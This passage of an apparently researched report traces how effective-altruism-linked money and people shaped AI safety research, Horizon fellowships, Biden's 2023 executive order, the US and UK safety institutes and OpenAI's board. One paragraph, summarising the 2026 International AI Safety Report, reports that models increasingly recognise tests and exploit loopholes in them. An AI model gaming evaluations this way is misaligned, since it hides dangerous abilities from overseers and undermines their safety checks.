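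Organisations like these matter more to effective altruism's influence than campaign groups do, because an official who has never heard of the movement may still use a chart from Epoch or a survey from the Forecasting Research Institute. Coefficient Giving may also be helping to shape the expectations it cites as a reason to spend more. It says that experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and it pays for some of the data and surveys that experts and journalists use to form those expectations.

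The overlap between funders of research and funders of advocacy would be a serious problem if the research were unreliable. Outsiders can check a measurement of computing power or rerun a benchmark, which limits how much a funder's preferences can distort the results. Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check, and their results can depend on who is on the panel and how the question is worded.

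Few people decide who gets the money. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him. Quick decisions suit people who expect transformative AI soon, but if the employees involved share a mistaken view, their colleagues have less chance to catch it.

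### How funding can shape belief

Funders can choose people who already agree with them and pay those people to work on their existing concerns. Grants can also change what recipients study or say, or make some questions so visible that people who never receive a grant come to see them as the important ones.

Funders can change a debate without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whose work to pay for. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think a catastrophe is a serious possibility, and a foundation pays 50 of them to work on it full time. The share of researchers who are worried is still 10 per cent. But if the other 950 write nothing on the subject, every new paper about it will come from someone who is worried, and a minister who asks for "the experts on AI risk" will meet only the 50 the foundation pays.

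There is good evidence that funders select in this way. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications. Campos and Schiff explain that early funders had no established courses or academic records to go by, so they backed people without the usual signs of credibility. Such a funder has little choice but to judge applicants by whether their reasoning makes sense to its staff, who are likely to favour people who think as they do.

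Funding also changes what people work on, as it does in every science. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester of teaching to do research on AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who has studied the field, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the professors thought of this as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". She worried that they hadn't looked into the ideology behind the money. But if they hadn't, they could still study the funder's question without adopting its beliefs.

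There is much less evidence that grants change what people say. In 2021 two researchers who had written a paper criticising the study of existential risk said that they had lost friends and collaborators over it, and that people had disagreed about whether they would also lose EA funding. Fear of losing funding can silence people even if no funder ever punishes criticism. But the Forecasting Research Institute took EA money and published forecasts in which superforecasters thought extinction by AI much less likely than specialists did. A fair test would compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, but funders rarely publish the names of people they turn down.

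Coefficient Giving has said little about its grantees' independence. In its announcement, it describes how staff encourage grantees to propose bigger plans and help create organisations that staff think should exist, but not how grantees protect their conclusions from the funder's preferences. It does say that its teams hedge across different timelines for AI. It is also seeking more donors, which would help if they thought differently from the existing ones.

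Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in its early years, and critics who worry about AI say this sped up a dangerous race. Campos and Schiff, citing Moskovitz, summarise a defence from the funders' side that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. That is a reasonable defence of the grant, but anyone who uses it can't also claim that grants don't affect recipients' decisions.

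### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

Ahmed and four colleagues published the most detailed account of how the field spreads its ideas, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in the journal First Monday in 2024. They asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices create and maintain what they call the AI safety "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

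Ahmed said in the Overthink episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the team began by studying the Future Fund in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was still rich. They wanted to see how a large amount of money would affect a small, tight-knit group. They traced the origins of the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then examined four activities that spread them: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

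Ahmed and colleagues found that people on the forums posted research without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly, because they thought the problem was urgent. Newcomers came mostly from computer science, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and tended to read the same few authors, including Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. Career advisers and student groups then helped some of them find jobs. Ahmed also recalls meeting people in EA-branded clothes who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas.

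Forecasts and surveys have a different use, because they put a number on a speculative worry. Ahmed says the community sets up its own think tanks and polling organisations, whose statistics about fear of AI then go to journalists and policymakers. She adds that established institutions have always worked this way, and she does not regard it as a distortion.

Prizes draw attention to whatever question the funder chooses. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its probabilities on AI, in either direction. FTX collapsed before the deadline. The offer shows that a funder can pay for disagreement, but it would also have led people to spend months on the odds of an AI catastrophe when they could have been studying other harms, such as wrongful arrests caused by face recognition.

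Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the overlapping groups form one coherent community. They expect it to keep influencing how the world discusses AI because its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. They are persuasive about the channels that connect these members, since people in this field do share forums, funders, books and career routes, and few other branches of computer science have anything similar.

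The study cannot show how much those channels changed beliefs outside the community, partly because ChatGPT came out in the year the research began. Ahmed told Overthink that sceptics on the community's fringes suddenly became very concerned when they saw its performance. She calls its free release a marketing stunt, but her account of the timing agrees with Bengio's. The study also deliberately leaves other communities, such as AI ethics, largely unexplored, so it can't establish that this one is more insular or better at getting attention. Because the team started from one EA-linked donor's list of grants, it would naturally find people with links to effective altruism and could more easily miss AI safety researchers who never needed such a donor.

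The journal's review process is another reason for some caution. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had complained that some of the papers generalised too much about people. He thought those reviewers were protecting their own community, and he may be right. But a reviewer from AI safety would have been the most likely to challenge the claim that the community is coherent.

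### How uniform the field is

Campos and Schiff's history supports a weaker version of that claim, that the field is fairly uniform in how it reasons and what it worries about but much less so in what it wants governments and companies to do. They report the common criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and attribute it partly to rationalist habits, such as a liking for numerical estimates. But they also describe deep disagreements. Some people in the field want to halt advanced AI until someone solves the technical problem, while others want to use today's language models to help solve it. Some think OpenAI and Anthropic are the companies most worth helping, while others blame them for speeding up the danger.

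*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a later study of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, gives some idea of how uniform their community is. More than half of the forum's users work in computing, and 64 per cent accept consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Moderators check every newcomer's first post, and users vote on what others should read. This filtering keeps out many poor posts, but it may also keep out people who argue in an unfamiliar style.

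Peer-reviewed research on AI safety looks very different. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases and followed references from 11 influential papers, which gave them 2,783 candidates, and read the 383 that met their criteria. The largest group was about noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a system classify things wrongly. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including whether a system would let people correct it. They argue that public discussion has narrowed to existential risk even though most published safety work is closer to ordinary engineering.

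That gap is what one would expect if money and attention had made one question unusually visible, but it is also partly a result of how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. They looked for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in many papers by researchers who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. They also left out the forums where much of the work on existential risk appears, and their search ended in November 2023, before the largest grants. The review still shows that a scientist can work on AI safety, in the ordinary sense of the term, without being involved in effective altruism.

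The community's habit of checking its own work informally has also drawn criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by working apart from academia, researchers avoided its problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) made a first attempt to measure this, using ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, so the result doesn't show that safety researchers check their work less than others in the field. Still, safety research needs more checking than most because governments may use its results to judge the risk of a disaster, and this small sample suggests that it isn't getting enough.

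Tracing this research into policy is harder still. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, pointed to a bipartisan Senate plan for AI that drew headlines for its focus on innovation but also had a section on safeguarding against AI risks. Frazier took that section as a sign of the safety community's political relevance, but news coverage could also have prompted senators to write it.

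### What the companies spend

AI companies have a direct financial interest in AI regulation, and they pay to influence it. In lobbying disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million and OpenAI $1.76 million. Meta's figure covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety and tax.

Comparing these sums with Coefficient Giving's much larger AI grants is misleading, because most of the grants pay for researchers' salaries and computing, whereas lobbying budgets pay people to persuade officials. Companies also have influence that doesn't appear in disclosures. Campos and Schiff note that companies can offer very high wages and control both the most capable models and the information needed to study them. Burrell and Metcalf go further, arguing that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. If grants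 can affect who does research and which questions get attention, a company's research budget can too.

Election spending is easier to compare. American charities may not back candidates, so donors who want to need separate organisations. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, started Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's advocacy arm.

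By June 2026 the rivalry had reached a congressional primary in Manhattan. *Open Thread 439*, on the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, called the contest "a proxy war between different Silicon Valley AI factions" and urged readers to vote for the safety side. The description fits the funding fairly well, since both sides had AI money behind them. Leading the Future had announced commitments five times the size of Anthropic's gift to Public First, though it had not necessarily spent that much. A politician who hears from Public First is therefore hearing partly from a company that would have to obey the rules and whose ties to effective altruism are disputed.

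## Fellows, advisers and officials in the United States and British governments

EA-linked money has paid for people who work inside government, and critics regard this as the movement's most direct route to power. In the simplest case, a foundation pays for a fellowship, a congressional office or federal agency takes on the fellow, the fellow briefs officials or drafts text, and a bill or an order follows. Grant records and the organisations' own websites document the payment and placement well. The briefing and drafting happen in private, and claims about whether the fellow changed the final text are almost always inferences.

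### Horizon's fellows

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship in Washington on AI and biotechnology policy. It wanted people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of these technologies, and expected most of them to have no policy experience. Fellows bound for Congress would train full-time for three weeks, then have three more to find an office. Those bound for agencies and think tanks would train part-time for eight weeks, then have two months to find a host. The programme would coach fellows and introduce them to hiring managers, but they had to secure their own placements. A congressional fellow's duties could include educating members on technology, building coalitions and drafting legislation.

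Government offices want these fellows because they have few experts of their own and someone else pays the salaries. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to do so. Open Philanthropy noted that TechCongress, an older programme, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service took over the fellowship in 2022, with about $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. By October 2023, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, more than a dozen fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had chosen three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

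| Host in 2023 | What the host said |
|---|---|
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, was working on his plan to license AI developers |
| Senator Martin Heinrich | The fellow always worked under senior staff, and the senator decided policy |
| Senator Todd Young | The fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement" in AI policy |
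| Senator Mike Rounds | Did not reply |
| House Science Committee | The fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act and had since joined the permanent staff |

These answers are weak evidence, because offices have an obvious reason to play down the work of someone employed by an outsider. Blumenthal's case most strongly suggests EA influence, because many EA-linked researchers also wanted licensing, but he could have got the idea elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Congress never passed a licensing law.

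It is also unclear whether a Horizon fellow influenced a later bill, the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced it in August 2025. It would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. Many EAs want to limit China's access to those chips, but so do national security hawks with no interest in the movement. Banks's office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked, for its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, but the final law left it out.

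Horizon's profiles of its fellows are better evidence of what they do. One describes a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who worked on "supporting export controls", and another describes a fellow who researched the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reported that every fellow who had finished the programme by then had stayed in policy or public service. A one-year grant can therefore lead to a career in the field, so the fellowships matter more than their number suggests.

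Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate body. Yet an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that ideological diversity was valued and that candidates were not expected to hold any particular worldview.

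Both accounts may be accurate. A programme that advertises for people interested in catastrophic risk will attract many who worry about it, even if nobody asks applicants about their views. The fellows' placements and opinions are still more varied than critics suggest. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too. According to the Washington Examiner, some fellows have published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments.

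Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He described the programme as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress, because Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that it was "misguided" to think the foundation or its grantees were after money. He and Zwetsloot pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional fellows. Stretton's rule would probably exclude many of those fellowships too, since most organisations that pay for science advisers have an interest in science policy.

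David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Horizon did not meet that request very well in 2023, when Zwetsloot did not answer Politico's question about what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million that year.

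### Jason Matheny's advice and career

Fellows are mostly junior. The senior American official with the clearest link to effective altruism is Jason Matheny, who described the link himself. In 2017 he directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In a talk that June, he urged an audience of effective altruists to take jobs in government (Matheny, 2017).

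Matheny first worked in global health, on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. In 2002 scientists assembled a polio virus from scratch, and he began to worry that somebody would use the same technique to make smallpox or something worse. Because of that worry, he went to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He decided that other people were better at the research, and that he could do more good by getting them money. One IARPA programme manager had more than $50 million to spend on screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, far more than Matheny expected to earn in his life.

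Matheny told the audience that even junior budget staff could influence very large decisions, and that a 10 per cent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision was worth a billion dollars in expectation. This applies the movement's usual arithmetic to a public budget instead of a donor's, and it leaves out whether the official's influence makes the decision better or worse. He also recommended working as a contractor or at a think tank, and moving between government, universities and industry.

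In September 2025 an unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had done everything he called for in the talk, deliberately placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and among its contractors. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. Matheny did want effective altruists to gain influence in government, but he said so openly in the talk, and the movement published the transcript. He also recommended jobs in global health and animal welfare as well as in catastrophic risk.

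Matheny's own career followed the advice closely. In 2019 he founded CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. He worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, led its policymaking on technology and national security. He then became chief executive of RAND. He was also on Horizon's advisory board for a time. Zwetsloot had worked at CSET.

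The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so in his case taxpayers, not the foundation, paid. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

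Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner conceded that CSET's funding does not show that its donors dictated Buchanan's opinions. The documents do show how a network forms when an official hires a colleague whose work he knows. It is harder to say what the network changed, because the first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, and some tightening of chip restrictions was likely whoever had the job.

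### RAND and the executive order of 2023

Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is the American policy text with the best-documented contribution from EA-linked people. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about the models' training and the results of safety tests. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to develop testing guidelines. Other sections covered discrimination, privacy, jobs and consumer protection.

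According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told RAND staff that month that their analyses had "informed" a key executive action expected the following week. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding more information. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 of the order. He added that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel six weeks before Biden signed it.

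RAND describes a smaller role. A spokesperson first said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked.

In every account RAND's researchers contributed, but the accounts differ on how much they wrote. Cruz's comparison with Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence than the reported drafts, because two texts can match when both repeat proposals already in circulation, as several of these were. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about the risks. RAND may well have affected how the reporting rule worked. It is less likely that the rule existed only because of RAND, since the White House had already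 been negotiating with the companies over testing.

Matheny had discretion over how RAND spent its 2023 grants from Open Philanthropy. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, told Politico that the money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. The guidelines alone are weak evidence, but one of RAND's results supports him. In January 2024 it published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The plans made with the model were not measurably better, which did not help anyone trying to alarm officials about AI and bioweapons.

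### The American safety institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman and senior Democrat, wrote to NIST to object to how it was choosing partners for planned research grants. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report, NIST staff had told committee aides that the agency would fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition. The members complained that AI safety researchers often hide behind secrecy and fail to give evidence for their claims. They cited as a worrying example a RAND report on AI and biological weapons that had not gone through academic peer review.

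The members did not name the intended recipients in their letter. An AI researcher and a person at a large technology company, both unnamed, told Politico that RAND was one of the recipients. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not decided anything. The members complained about procedure and scientific quality, and would have had reason to do so whatever the researchers thought about extinction risk.

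The dispute over Paul Christiano was more directly about effective altruism. Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, was in line for a senior post at the institute. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign because they feared his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity. VentureBeat cited at least two unnamed sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. One of them alleged that the agency had rushed the hiring, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, reportedly ordered the appointment.

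Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and he pointed out elsewhere that the order's deadlines required quick hiring. He also sympathised with the scientists, because NIST measures things that exist and was now supposed to evaluate what he called "hypothetical risks". Raimondo went ahead with the appointment, and the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names Christiano as head of AI safety.

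Christiano had helped invent the technique that companies use to train chatbots from human ratings, and his center had run some of the first tests for dangerous abilities in language models. Very few people had that experience in 2024, and most of them had worked somewhere with EA funding, so a government that wanted to test advanced models would have found it hard to avoid people with ties to the movement. This influence came more from the grants of earlier years than from any pressure on Raimondo.

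### The British taskforce and the Bletchley summit

Britain moved faster than the United States and relied more on people with links to the movement. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on AI that barely mentioned existential risk. By the autumn the government had a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models and was preparing an international summit on their dangers. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, to run the taskforce. In April Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy humanity.

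Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the group now called METR, had received money from effective altruism (EA) donors. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who joined the staff, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and called himself "EA-adjacent". The advisory board included Christiano and Bengio, but also the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser.

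Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, spoke at the EA Global conference in London in June 2023. He encouraged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or take a secondment there, because each side knew too little about the other. He also cautioned that apocalyptic talk does not usually persuade policymakers. A government spokesperson said Clifford was not part of the core movement, and disputed that effective altruism had influenced British AI policy.

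Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, doubted that lobbying explained the change. He said groups like his had been petitioning ministers about extreme risks for years, and he was not sure they had become any better at it: "I just think the world's gotten worse." The timing supports him, since GPT-4 appeared two weeks before the white paper, Hinton gave his warning in May, and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the same month.

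But when ministers became interested, EA-linked groups had proposals ready. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank whose main funder was Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, presented Downing Street with a paper on regulating the most advanced models, which discussed licensing. It had worked on the paper with GovAI and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge and does not identify as an effective altruist, opposed sending staff from such groups into government. He thought people with deep connections to the companies could not regulate them fairly.

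The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Effective altruism cannot explain why China signed, though British officials had chosen the subject and prepared the text. Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body that tests whether models can, for example, help make weapons, hack or escape human control.

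Parliament was less persuaded by the argument about extinction. In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance. Existential risk came last, though the list was not necessarily a ranking. The committee attributed the fear to "some people" and said that if they were right, the government would need to protect national security.

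In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that existential risks from AI were almost certain not to materialise within three years, and highly likely not to do so within ten. It asked the government to keep monitoring them, but to rebalance its strategy towards AI's opportunities and more immediate harms. The effective altruism movement's contacts were mainly with ministers, advisers and officials, while the committee took evidence more widely and came to a different view.

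### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Britain asked Bengio to chair it and provided the staff who organise it. The resulting International AI Safety Report is somewhat like the reviews of climate science that governments use. It summarises published research and makes no policy recommendations.

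More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and the writers have the final say over the content. Britain's choice of Bengio as chairman mattered more than the choice of reviewers, because he was already one of the best-known scientists warning about human extinction when he was appointed.

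The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It says that current systems are not capable of this but show early signs of the abilities they would need. Models now more often recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The report says that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some find the idea implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe the harm would be.

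Some of the writers came from institutes with EA funding, including GovAI. The senior advisers to the first full edition, in January 2025, included Hinton and Russell, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued against basing policy on estimates of extinction risk. The report presents the concerns that effective altruists promoted but also states clearly that many experts do not share them, which makes it more balanced than the advice a minister is likely to get from a single fellow or adviser.

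### What officials said about effective altruism

Few people in office spoke of effective altruism as warmly as Matheny and Clifford did. More often, politicians accepted the warnings about AI and said nothing about the movement. After hearing Alstott and other witnesses in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said their testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Schumer noted that the experts he met were divided, but he thought the possible harm was too severe to ignore. Rounds shared the movement's worry about AI-assisted biological warfare, but he refused to significantly slow American companies while China raced ahead, a policy closer to the companies' position than to the movement's.

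*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico report from the end of 2023, describes an advocate from the Future of Life Institute urging Representative Ted Lieu of California to restrict the release of open models, which anyone can download. Lieu was noncommittal. He told Politico that he thought people who warned of existential threats believed what they were saying, but he wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate biased face recognition.

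Other Democrats were even less receptive to warnings about extreme risks. Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about "existential things" but more concerned about systems that already sort job applications. Representative Valerie Foushee dismissed the extreme risks as "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Kamala Harris, then vice-president, argued in a London speech during the Bletchley summit that AI's threats to individuals and communities deserved attention alongside threats to humanity.

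Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, told Politico it was a mistake to treat his foundation's focus on catastrophe as "a dismissal of all other research". He said its work on pandemics had also looked speculative until COVID arrived. He acknowledged real disagreement among experts and said the foundation did not want to hide it.

An anonymous researcher in Washington said that frightening scenarios can impress a policymaker for a meeting or two, but the subject "falls off their mind" if the visitor never suggests anything to do about it. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that EAs were struggling to get through to policymakers because they asked for huge changes, while Washington expects modest ones. If so, RAND's drafts and Horizon's fellows probably achieved more than the warnings did, because they gave officials text and labour they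 could use.

Cruz was among the officials most hostile to effective altruism before Trump returned to office. In his letter to Matheny, he presented the executive order as part of a campaign to control speech and called NIST's safety standards "woke". The movement's opponents in Washington disagreed about what was wrong with it, since several critics on the left were saying at the time that EA-linked advisers cared too little about racial bias.

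### After January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting rule that RAND had worked on. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported fears that planned job cuts might end the American safety institute, where most employees were still on probation. The institute stayed open, and that June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

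CAISI has since had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and replaced him within days with Chris Fall. A department official said only that it had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, 2026). MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the director of NIST took over temporarily. In June, before Fall resigned, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its tests of advanced models. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) does not say who gave the reported orders.

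RAND and Horizon adjusted to the new Trump administration. RAND told Fox News in 2025 that much of its AI work now concerned parts of Trump's AI plan, including model testing, secure data centres and energy. Horizon kept recruiting fellows, and by late 2025 its placements included the Commerce Department and the White House.

In February 2025 the Labour government also renamed Britain's institute, calling it the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This brought the institute's work, if anything, closer to the severe risks that effective altruists emphasise. People with links to the movement's institutions remained influential. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had worked at GovAI, and in 2025 she became the prime minister's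 adviser on AI.

Concern about dangerous models returned to Washington under an administration unsympathetic to effective altruism. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. The Horizon Launchpad newsletter *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director led much of the drafting. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took part in meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach that the order adopted. As with ChatGPT in 2023, a new model had drawn officials' attention, but the White House wrote its response without the advisers Biden had relied on.

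## Effective altruism in the AI companies

Governments usually learn about new AI dangers from the companies that build the models, as White House officials did when they met Anthropic about Mythos. A developer can study a model for months before anyone outside sees it. The developer's staff choose which dangerous abilities to test for, publish the results and brief officials. The British and American institutes run their own tests, but mostly on models that companies have agreed to share. A few employees of OpenAI or Anthropic who fear a catastrophe may therefore affect what officials believe more than many outside campaigners do.

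### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a small non-profit, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. The foundation expected to gain more from this partnership than from the work the grant funded.

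Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed society within 20 years, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A seat at such a laboratory would let Karnofsky argue for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The foundation also hoped the partnership would make safety research more respectable and a better career for top scientists.

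The announcement disclosed a conflict of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Critics inside the wider community objected within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the real benefit to OpenAI was endorsement as a safety project.

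Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did. According to one second-hand account, it did, but a confidentiality agreement kept the details private, so outsiders cannot check. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded a competitor.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, so the dismissal needed the votes of all four others. Two of those four had links to effective altruism through their work. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, the Georgetown think tank it funded, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neither Ilya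 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, nor Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, was known as an effective altruist.

The directors gave no details for days, leaving others to explain the firing. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and much of the press described the dispute as a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

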